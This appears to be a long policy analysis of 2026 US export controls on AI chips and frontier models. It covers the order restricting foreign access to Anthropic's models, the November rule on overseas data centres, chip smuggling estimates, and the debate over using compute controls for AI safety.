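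Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. It is drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, so the proposed standard would tend to support Anthropic's side of the dispute. But even a standard that favoured the industry would give officials criteria they could use to explain a decision.

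### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration before the export order. It had wanted limits on how the armed forces used its models, and after contract talks broke down, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that all this had led some people to suspect that officials were targeting the company.

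Several facts suggest otherwise. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to want Anthropic's models shut down. Bessent, who handled the matter, had a reputation for being more reasonable than Hegseth, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that he worked to restore relations with the company. White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. Commerce lifted them within three weeks, and none of the commitments Anthropic announced the same day concerned military use, the subject of the Pentagon dispute.

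Anthropic was not the only company affected. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Anthropic, by contrast, had received an order backed by criminal penalties. Officials say they tried asking Anthropic first. An article in Lawfare accepts this and faults the company for dismissing their concerns, adding that it had earlier declined a request to delay the release. OpenAI also knew from Anthropic's case that refusing a request could lead to an order.

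The evidence doesn't establish why officials issued the order. They may have been sincerely worried about hacking and also less patient with a company they disliked. Separating the two motives would require internal records or a similar case involving a company on better terms with the White House.

### What the allies concluded

Foreign governments had worried for some time that Washington could switch off American technology they relied on, and the order did this to a product people were already using. A country that can't buy more chips keeps the ones it has, but Fable's users lost access the same day.

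Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, repeated that Europe was not a security risk, as she had said when objecting to the Diffusion Rule's tiers.

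Others were blunter. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if others control the infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain. Nolan (2026) collected these and similar reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

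The order also interrupted defensive work. Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including hospitals and power and water companies, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. At the G7 summit in France, days after the shutdown, allied representatives and Lutnick discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. His argument appealed to the administration's own goal of having the world build on American technology.

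An IAPP commentary points out that Americans lost access to the models too, and suggests that officials singled out foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool available. It therefore goes too far to say that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. Allies still had some reason to feel like an afterthought, since the partial exemption of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first.

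Replacing American models would be very difficult. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that only a handful of states could hope to train models as good as the leading ones. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers where they can, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American order meant to protect security could push allies towards China's AI.

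### Was this mission creep?

The order's purpose looks like denial. Officials responded to a new report of risk, even if they overestimated it, and lifted the order after Anthropic dealt with the reported problem. In return, the company promised to give the government early access to new models, share information about jailbreaks and provide computing power for government testing. All of this relates to the danger, which sets the case apart from the Gulf deals and the H20.

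The order extended export controls to the use of cloud software, which BIS had treated as outside export law for years. Lutnick made this change in a private letter that did not cover comparable models. By contrast, when BIS extended its controls to the A800 chip in 2023, it published a rule that applied to every company.

An export control is also a poor tool for this risk. If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones, American criminals could have kept using Fable, and the jailbreak, while a hospital in Lyon lost access. The order also kept the company's foreign researchers away from the models for two weeks, though they might have helped fix the problem.

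The order was weakest on procedure. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments didn't have to approve is-informed letters and that there had been no interagency review. That may be enough under the regulation on military intelligence, which provides for such letters. It is a weaker defence under the section on emerging technologies, which, as the four House members had pointed out, requires an interagency process and public notice before officials identify a technology. Although Anthropic objected to the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

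The export order was probably meant to reduce a safety risk, but the way officials carried it out left outsiders unable to tell it from an arbitrary order. It has also given officials new leverage over developers. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. When asked how he would get the next company to take part, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

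## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Five months after cutting foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department again addressed the remote use of American technology. This time the technology was chips, and the department published a rule with its reasons. The rule tightened controls on China and took effect on 19 November 2026, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. That timing suggests officials had not simply drifted from security towards deal-making.

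### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026 because the end of the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. But Chinese companies did not need a licence to rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

Renting data centres abroad had become a bigger gap in the export controls than smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

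The new rule restricts the renting of computing power by controlling chip shipments. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows but does not fully overturn BIS's earlier position that cloud computing is not an export.

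"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips

or about 214 of the best chip in the comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer order each year without a licence. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used to define a controlled model. Chinese companies can still rent enough for ordinary business, but nowhere near enough to train a leading model.

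Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. Without that provision, an operator could split a large cluster into several small ones on paper. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but quite well for running finished models for customers.

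A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive still needs a licence, because the change of use itself requires one. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also suggests that some earlier rentals were already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls this contestable, and it fits poorly with what BIS used to tell cloud companies.

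The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products and videos that people see online, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. This spares Chinese shopping and social media companies a good deal of disruption. But chips used to recommend videos can be switched to training a language model the same day, so someone has to keep checking what the data centre is doing.

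The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to accept assurances from designers in restricted countries that an advanced chip isn't controlled. In addition, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers and the control on model weights. It kept the part that extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips shipped between any two countries. The new data-centre control would be much weaker without that part.

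### The exemption for American companies

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports must be monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

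There is a decent security argument for the exemption, as there was in the Gulf, because American cloud companies have more to lose than local ones from breaking American law. The exemption also applies only to the licence requirement for the five countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission before it supplies Chinese customers with more than 760 H100s' worth of computing power.

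The Super Micro case suggests, though, that nationality is a crude test of trustworthiness. The Diffusion Rule required American operators to guard their server rooms and account for their chips, whereas this exemption relies on reports.

The treatment of allied companies is harder to justify. Under the Diffusion Rule, a cloud company from France or Japan could have applied for much the same worldwide approval as an American one. Now a French company opening a data centre in Singapore has to wait for a licence, while its American competitor does not. The difference in diversion risk between them is probably small, and BIS could have addressed it by exempting only allied companies that agreed to inspections. Lower risk may explain why BIS exempted some companies, but commercial advantage better explains why all of them are American.

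### How many chips were getting through

Smuggling estimates have to rely on indirect evidence. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the figure for the planned Saudi data centre, that is about 480,000 chips, or more if many are older models that use less power. The earlier estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 was 450,000 chips, so the two are at least of the same order of magnitude.

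Part of the evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. The gap is mainly due to different recording methods rather than wrongdoing. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

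Prices are more revealing, because servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary servers and about right for a machine with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its more detailed data, so outsiders can't check most of it, but the customs figures are public.

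They also believe that the largest source of diverted chips is the United States, from which traders re-export them. If so, the five-country licence covers only part of the smuggling problem, and the exemption for American companies looks even more generous.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of diverting chips to China and supplying computing power to Chinese customers. According to press reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then left Megaspeed off the Entity List for months while other departments pressed to add it.

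Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the quarrel public on 13 November, saying that Treasury, State and Defense had all wanted to restrict Megaspeed but that "Commerce has the pen", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*. Bessent also said Trump had made it clear that China should not get "any Nvidia chips above H100s", according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with the administration's decision to license the H200, which is more capable than the H100.

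Commerce may have had a better reason for waiting than a call from Nvidia. *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case and opened a criminal investigation. Prosecutors sometimes prefer that other agencies don't alert a suspect. But if that was why Commerce waited, it is odd that three other departments still wanted the listing.

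Critics of the handling of the Megaspeed case complained that officials had let a security control weaken to suit an American company, as critics had over the satellite launches of the 1990s.

Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm at the centre of the Nvidia scandal*. Trump had lobbied for his return. Huang is one of the best-known supporters of selling advanced chips to China, so within a few hours Washington had punished a suspected source of diverted chips and the president had regained an ally in arguing for more exports.

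### "Written by and at the direction of" the Treasury

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The statement may be incomplete. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing such a rule and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Treasury may have taken over a draft Commerce had already prepared. The wording could be Treasury claiming credit or Commerce disclaiming responsibility for a rule it disliked, and nothing published so far shows which.

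Who wrote the rule matters little legally, as long as BIS issues it under its own authority, but it matters more for judging the motive. Treasury isn't one of the departments that Congress told the president to rely on for export controls, and Bessent, who described the H20 ban as a negotiating chip, has been one of the main negotiators with China. A sceptic could reasonably wonder whether his department wrote this rule to have something to trade in Shenzhen.

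Unlike the short-lived restriction on chip design software, this rule came with detailed reasons and a comment period, and it applies to data centres worldwide. Nobody announced terms on which China could have it lifted.

Domestic politics explains the timing better than the summit does. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Officials had known about renting for years, but the administration only issued a warning about it when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The risk was real throughout, but by November it had become embarrassing to leave it alone.

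The tightening is still evidence against a steady drift away from security. Officials acted for the purpose they gave in 2022, even though the change risked Chinese retaliation and cost American chipmakers sales. But it also shows that whether the US denies access to chips can depend on who is winning an argument inside the administration.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects counting on Chinese customers are now at risk and that investors and lenders are reassessing them.

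Companies acted before BIS had enforced anything. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, that banks paused loans, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

The Malaysian government mostly cooperated. On 12 November, before the rule came out, it was considering a law to monitor how data centres use advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Six days later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. The government was investigating alleged re-exports and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*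 (2026).

Malaysia also prepared a warning for data centres about the listed companies after the Entity List decision. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. The new rule would require a licence for an arrangement like that if it was large enough.

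Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating on 1 December, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That leaves a large disagreement, because the licence requirement for the five countries applies only to non-American companies.

BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The Commerce Secretary can also add more countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Demanding that Malaysia police its data centres lowers the risk that justified the control, but officials could use the same powers to ask for investment or tariff cuts instead. There is no sign that they have done so.

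### Beijing waits

China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the understandings between Trump and Xi and threatened unspecified countermeasures. But it then extended its suspension of some mineral controls, when it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. A Chinese airline also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what to do, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping "a re-escalation switch" in case of further restrictions. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Trump's support for Huang had reassured the Chinese.

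If Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, the two governments can bargain over enforcement. BIS reviews applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial it applies when a Chinese company wants to buy the same chips for a data centre abroad. Officials could approve nearly all the rentals or hardly any without changing the rule, and outsiders would struggle to tell why.

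### Chips that never leave America

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still rent chips in the United States, or even build data centres there and use them from China. The rule covers chips that someone exports or moves within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a server that stays in Texas. This could push Chinese customers from Malaysian data centres to American ones, which American officials can monitor and cut off more easily. The shift would also bring business to the owners of the American data centres.

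Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to bring remote use under export law. BIS would then no longer have to treat a change of customers as a transfer of hardware. The bill isn't among the three that negotiators are adding to the defence package, though Nanos and colleagues expect further legislation on remote access. The Act would keep a president from bargaining over remote access only if Congress made the controls mandatory.

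### Two ways it could go

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how different policies would affect the American lead in computing power. It measures that lead by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that the United States ends smuggling and unregulated renting, which would be hard given the record so far. The results for 2030 also depend on how quickly Chinese factories increase their output of AI chips.

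| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the larger lead in every column. But the comparison assumes that American policy doesn't affect Chinese output, which the two sides dispute. Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If they are right, the realistic choice for 2030 is between strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth and renting with slow Chinese growth, and the American lead is fivefold in both cases. Supporters of strict controls can answer that Beijing is already pushing self-reliance as hard as it can, as its reluctance to let in H200s suggests.

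Even on Huang's assumption, strict enforcement would produce a much larger lead in 2027. The value of that lead depends on how AI develops. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If this soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, the lead in 2027 matters most, but if its effects come gradually, the United States might do better to keep Chinese companies as paying customers.

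The figures also count a rented chip the same as one a Chinese company owns. In the first scenario, part of China's computing power would sit in data centres that Washington could switch off, so the American lead in a crisis would be larger than the table shows. Chinese leaders know this, so they may not let their companies depend on rented chips for long.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep the administration from committing to either.

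## What this record means for chip chokepoints justified by AI safety

The United States has controlled chips mainly to stay ahead of China. Many people who worry about AI itself want governments to control chips so that no one, American or Chinese, can train a model that could cause a catastrophe. They would rely on the same supply chain, and probably some of the same laws, as the officials who traded the H20 for magnets.

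### The case for governing chips

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Chips are easier to govern than the data and algorithms developers also need, because anyone can copy those and a government can't take back a published method. A government can withhold chips from a particular buyer, count them, and work out roughly how large a model they could train. It can also find them, because a big data centre is hard to hide. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that the largest training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

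Very few firms make these chips or the tools for making them. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct. But developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. A rule based on computing power lets a regulator step in before training starts.

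The same properties make chips useful for coercion. Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponised interdependence* that a few hubs handle much of the world's traffic in money, goods and information. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). A registry of every advanced chip would let its keeper watch other countries' AI projects, and export licensing already lets the United States cut off their chip supply. Belfield's plan openly depends on this power, since access to chips would be the reward for accepting safety rules.

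### Will whoever holds a chokepoint misuse it?

Advocates of decentralised AI want many people to be able to build and run powerful models, often by publishing the weights. Their argument against chip controls goes roughly like this:

1. A government that controls a chokepoint can gain a great deal by using it for purposes it didn't announce.
2. Sooner or later, some government will do so.
3. A control strong enough to prevent dangerous AI would give a government power over the whole industry.
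4. Such a control would therefore end up serving other purposes, and the world is safer without it.

Past cases give considerable support to the claim that governments eventually use export controls for purposes other than the stated one. Clinton's officials used encryption licences to influence how American companies designed their products, and three administrations rewarded China's promises about missiles with satellite launches. Biden's officials refused to trade away their chip controls, but Trump's were doing so less than three years after the first rule. Famous cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, though, because controls used only for their stated purpose attract little attention.

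Technology companies made a related argument in July 2026, when the administration was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta warned that concentrating AI in a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect. Another letter, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, called for safeguards based on a model's capabilities, users and deployment, regardless of whether its weights were public. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which were lobbying the other way, sell access to closed ones.

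Defenders of chip controls can reply that any state power can drift from its original purpose. Governments have used taxes and police forces for bad purposes, but few people conclude that there should be no taxes or police. Whether a power is worth keeping depends on how much harm it prevents. Chip controls that officials sometimes abuse may still be worth having if uncontrolled AI could kill millions of people, but probably not if AI is about as dangerous as ordinary software.

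Leaving chips unregulated wouldn't remove the chokepoint either. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would still dominate their markets, and American officials could impose a control within days, as they did with the H20. This reply works well for export licences, which already exist, but is much weaker for kill switches and a worldwide chip registry, which would give governments powers they don't yet have.

In many of the recent cases, officials also did the opposite of what decentralists fear, loosening controls on the H20, the H200 and sales to the Gulf in return for minerals, money or investment. Someone who thinks those controls protected the public should want laws that make it harder for officials to bargain them away. Abandoning the controls would remove them with nothing in return, when critics have already accused officials of getting too little for loosening them.

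### When computing power stands in for the harm

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, are more concerned with how officials measure danger than with their motives. They call the problem "objective drift", and their argument has four steps:

1. Officials want to prevent harm from AI, but they regulate computing power because it is easier to measure.
2. They have never defined the harm precisely enough to test for it.
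3. Without a test, they can move the limit on computing power without showing that the danger has changed.
4. The control therefore drifts towards whatever they care about at the time, such as the competitiveness of American industry.

Gupta and Reddie give two examples. When the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it hardly mentioned the dangers the rule was meant to reduce. Trump then approved H200 sales for a share of the revenue, and the debate became a negotiation over business interests.

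They also argue that computing power is a poor measure of military danger. Ukraine's armed forces use small AI models that run on Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. There is also a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Controls on the most powerful chips would do little about either.

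The complaint about definitions is only partly fair to the 2022 rule. BIS named nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare, among other things, but it had no way to tell how much a given chip would help with them.

A better definition might not have saved the H20 controls. In the 1990s officials knew exactly how much harder a 56-bit encryption key was to break than a 40-bit one, and they still relaxed the limit in return for business plans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent openly called the H20 ban a negotiating chip. A definition restrains officials only if the law makes them use it, for example by requiring published evidence that a risk has fallen before they loosen a control.

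Gupta and Reddie propose to define AI weaponisation by its effects and to test models with regularly updated benchmarks. Their definition covers any system immediately capable of causing physical, digital or psychological harm, of creating "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", or of materially helping with either. This would include a great deal of ordinary software, so officials could still apply the definition selectively.

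Defining the harm would be even harder for a regime concerned with accidents or loss of control, because nobody has yet seen an AI system escape human control on a catastrophic scale, whereas a government can describe a hypersonic missile. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for halting dangerous training runs anywhere in the world. They prefer a limit on computing power to one based on tests because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

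Any such limit goes out of date quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. BIS chose 10^26 operations as its threshold for controlled models in January 2025, 23 months ago. If the estimate is right, a developer could now match the performance of a model at that threshold with

10^26 ÷ 2^(23/8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

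or about a seventh as many. A regulator who wanted to keep covering the same abilities would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more developers. Belfield expects it to rise instead, so that it applies only to the few most advanced models. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to very different regimes, and officials could switch from one to the other while claiming only to update a number.

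Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which an expert panel regularly reviews the limit and uses tests of what models can do to decide how far to move it. This would give outsiders something to check, although governments would still choose the experts.

### Galileo and the search for alternatives

Coercion can also weaken the chokepoint that makes it possible. Applied to chips, the argument is:

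1. Governments that fear losing a technology look for alternatives, even expensive ones.
2. A country with an alternative no longer has to obey the control.
3. Countries that have experienced coercion also doubt the reasons they hear for new controls, even when the reasons are sincere.
4. Each coercive use of chip controls therefore makes a later safety regime weaker and harder to negotiate.

Satellite navigation is a good example of the search for alternatives. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China between them spent tens of billions of dollars on systems of their own, called Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the possibility of losing the signal was enough to make even allies seek alternatives,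 because no American promise could be completely credible. Europe probably also wanted the jobs and the technology, so fear of losing GPS can't explain its whole investment.

Other countries have actual American decisions to worry about, not just possible ones. In June 2026, American officials cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. Even the Diffusion Rule, which was withdrawn before its quotas took effect, showed other governments that the United States was "willing and able to control AI compute access", in the words of CNAS (2025).

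But AI is much harder to replace than GPS. A navigation system stays useful for years, while a country that builds a leading AI model has to build a better one almost immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that moves its data from Microsoft's servers to its own Nvidia chips still depends on the United States.

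For most countries, then, leaving is a distant threat. China is the main exception because it has the money, the engineers and a large home market, and it was already trying to make its own chips.

The effect on trust may matter sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University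 pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

These are fair points, but they don't prove that American bargaining caused the distrust. China's government has its own reasons to reject any limit on its AI industry, and it might have said the same if the US had never bargained over the H20.

The two governments have also cooperated to some extent on safety. Ten days after Stan's article, Trump and Xi launched an official dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they would set up a line of communication about AI safety. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither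 side had to give up chips or admit inspectors, so these steps are little evidence of whether they could agree on something harder.

### Safety arguments that depend on rivalry

Supporters of compute governance can object that all these cases come from regimes designed to hold back a rival. CoCom existed to keep the Soviet bloc weak, and BIS wrote the chip controls with China in mind. Controls on a rival lend themselves to bargaining because the rival badly wants relief. A true safety regime would treat a reckless training run in California the same as one in Shanghai.

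Some campaigners, such as the activist group PauseAI, want a pause enforced by a treaty that China would also sign, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Under such a treaty, the United States would restrict its own companies too, so the export controls of the past 75 years are only loosely comparable.

But some of the most influential safety arguments depend on keeping China behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He opposes stopping AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Rhodium Group reasons that if AI that builds better AI is as powerful and dangerous as Anthropic believes, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

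This position is coherent because a country with a two-year lead could spend one of those years on safety and remain ahead, but would be afraid to stop if its lead were only two months. Amodei told ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed." Anthropic has also argued for the controls in Congress, where Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told senators that chips and the tools to make them were the biggest factor under American control in whether China caught up.

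The difficulty is that a control with this purpose looks exactly the same from Beijing as one meant to preserve American dominance. It restricts the same chips and harms the same companies. It would also tempt American officials in the same way, because China would still pay for relief. (Anthropic gains commercially if its Chinese competitors are short of chips. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it does make the argument harder for Chinese readers to accept.)

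Talk of a race can also undermine safety rules at home. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how governments and companies argue that safety regulation must be removed because it would let the other side win. Amodei wants both export controls on China and strict rules for American companies. A politician who accepts only his argument about beating China could keep the controls without the rules.

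Some supporters of export controls argue that keeping China behind might persuade it to sign a pause, since it would have little reason to accept one if it were about to win the race. Officials would then trade chips for a safety agreement, which would at least be related to the danger from AI. They can make this trade only if they haven't already given up the controls for minerals and soybeans and China expects them to honour the agreement.

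In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but argues that a slowdown in one country wouldn't work. Anyone who wants to slow AI would then have to get both the US and China to restrain themselves and to believe that the other is doing the same.

### How earlier limits held up

Congress and American allies have tried several ways of keeping export controls to their purpose. Writing the purpose down achieved the least, because the aims in the Export Control Reform Act are broad and hard to enforce in court. The stated purpose still had some value as a baseline. BIS had defended the 2022 rule on military grounds, so critics could show that trading the H20 for magnets departed from that purpose.

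The ban on licence fees is far more specific, but the administration collected its share through a tariff instead, and hardly anyone who could challenge this in court wants to. Even a clear prohibition does little if nobody sues to enforce it, so a safety law would need to specify who could sue.

CoCom's unanimity rule worked better. It kept the Soviet gas pipeline off the shared list, and when President Reagan acted without the allies, he had to give up within a year. It could also have stopped members from selling exceptions, since any member could block one. Under a similar rule today, the United States couldn't have licensed the H200 for China if Japan or the Netherlands had objected.

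An allied veto shouldn't inspire too much confidence. CoCom's members seldom blocked an exception, and in its early years most of them depended on American aid. Allies that need American chips might be just as reluctant to use a veto.

Export controls written into law held when Congress gave the president no power to waive them. The 1989 ban on launching satellites in China allowed waivers, which presidents used repeatedly. The 1998 law that put satellites under the State Department had no waiver, and it lasted 15 years. It also burdened trade with Japan and NATO countries long after many officials wanted to change it. A law that no president can bargain away is hard to correct when it turns out to be wrong, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

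Congress also has commercial interests. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for chips, regardless of what foreign buyers planned to do with them.

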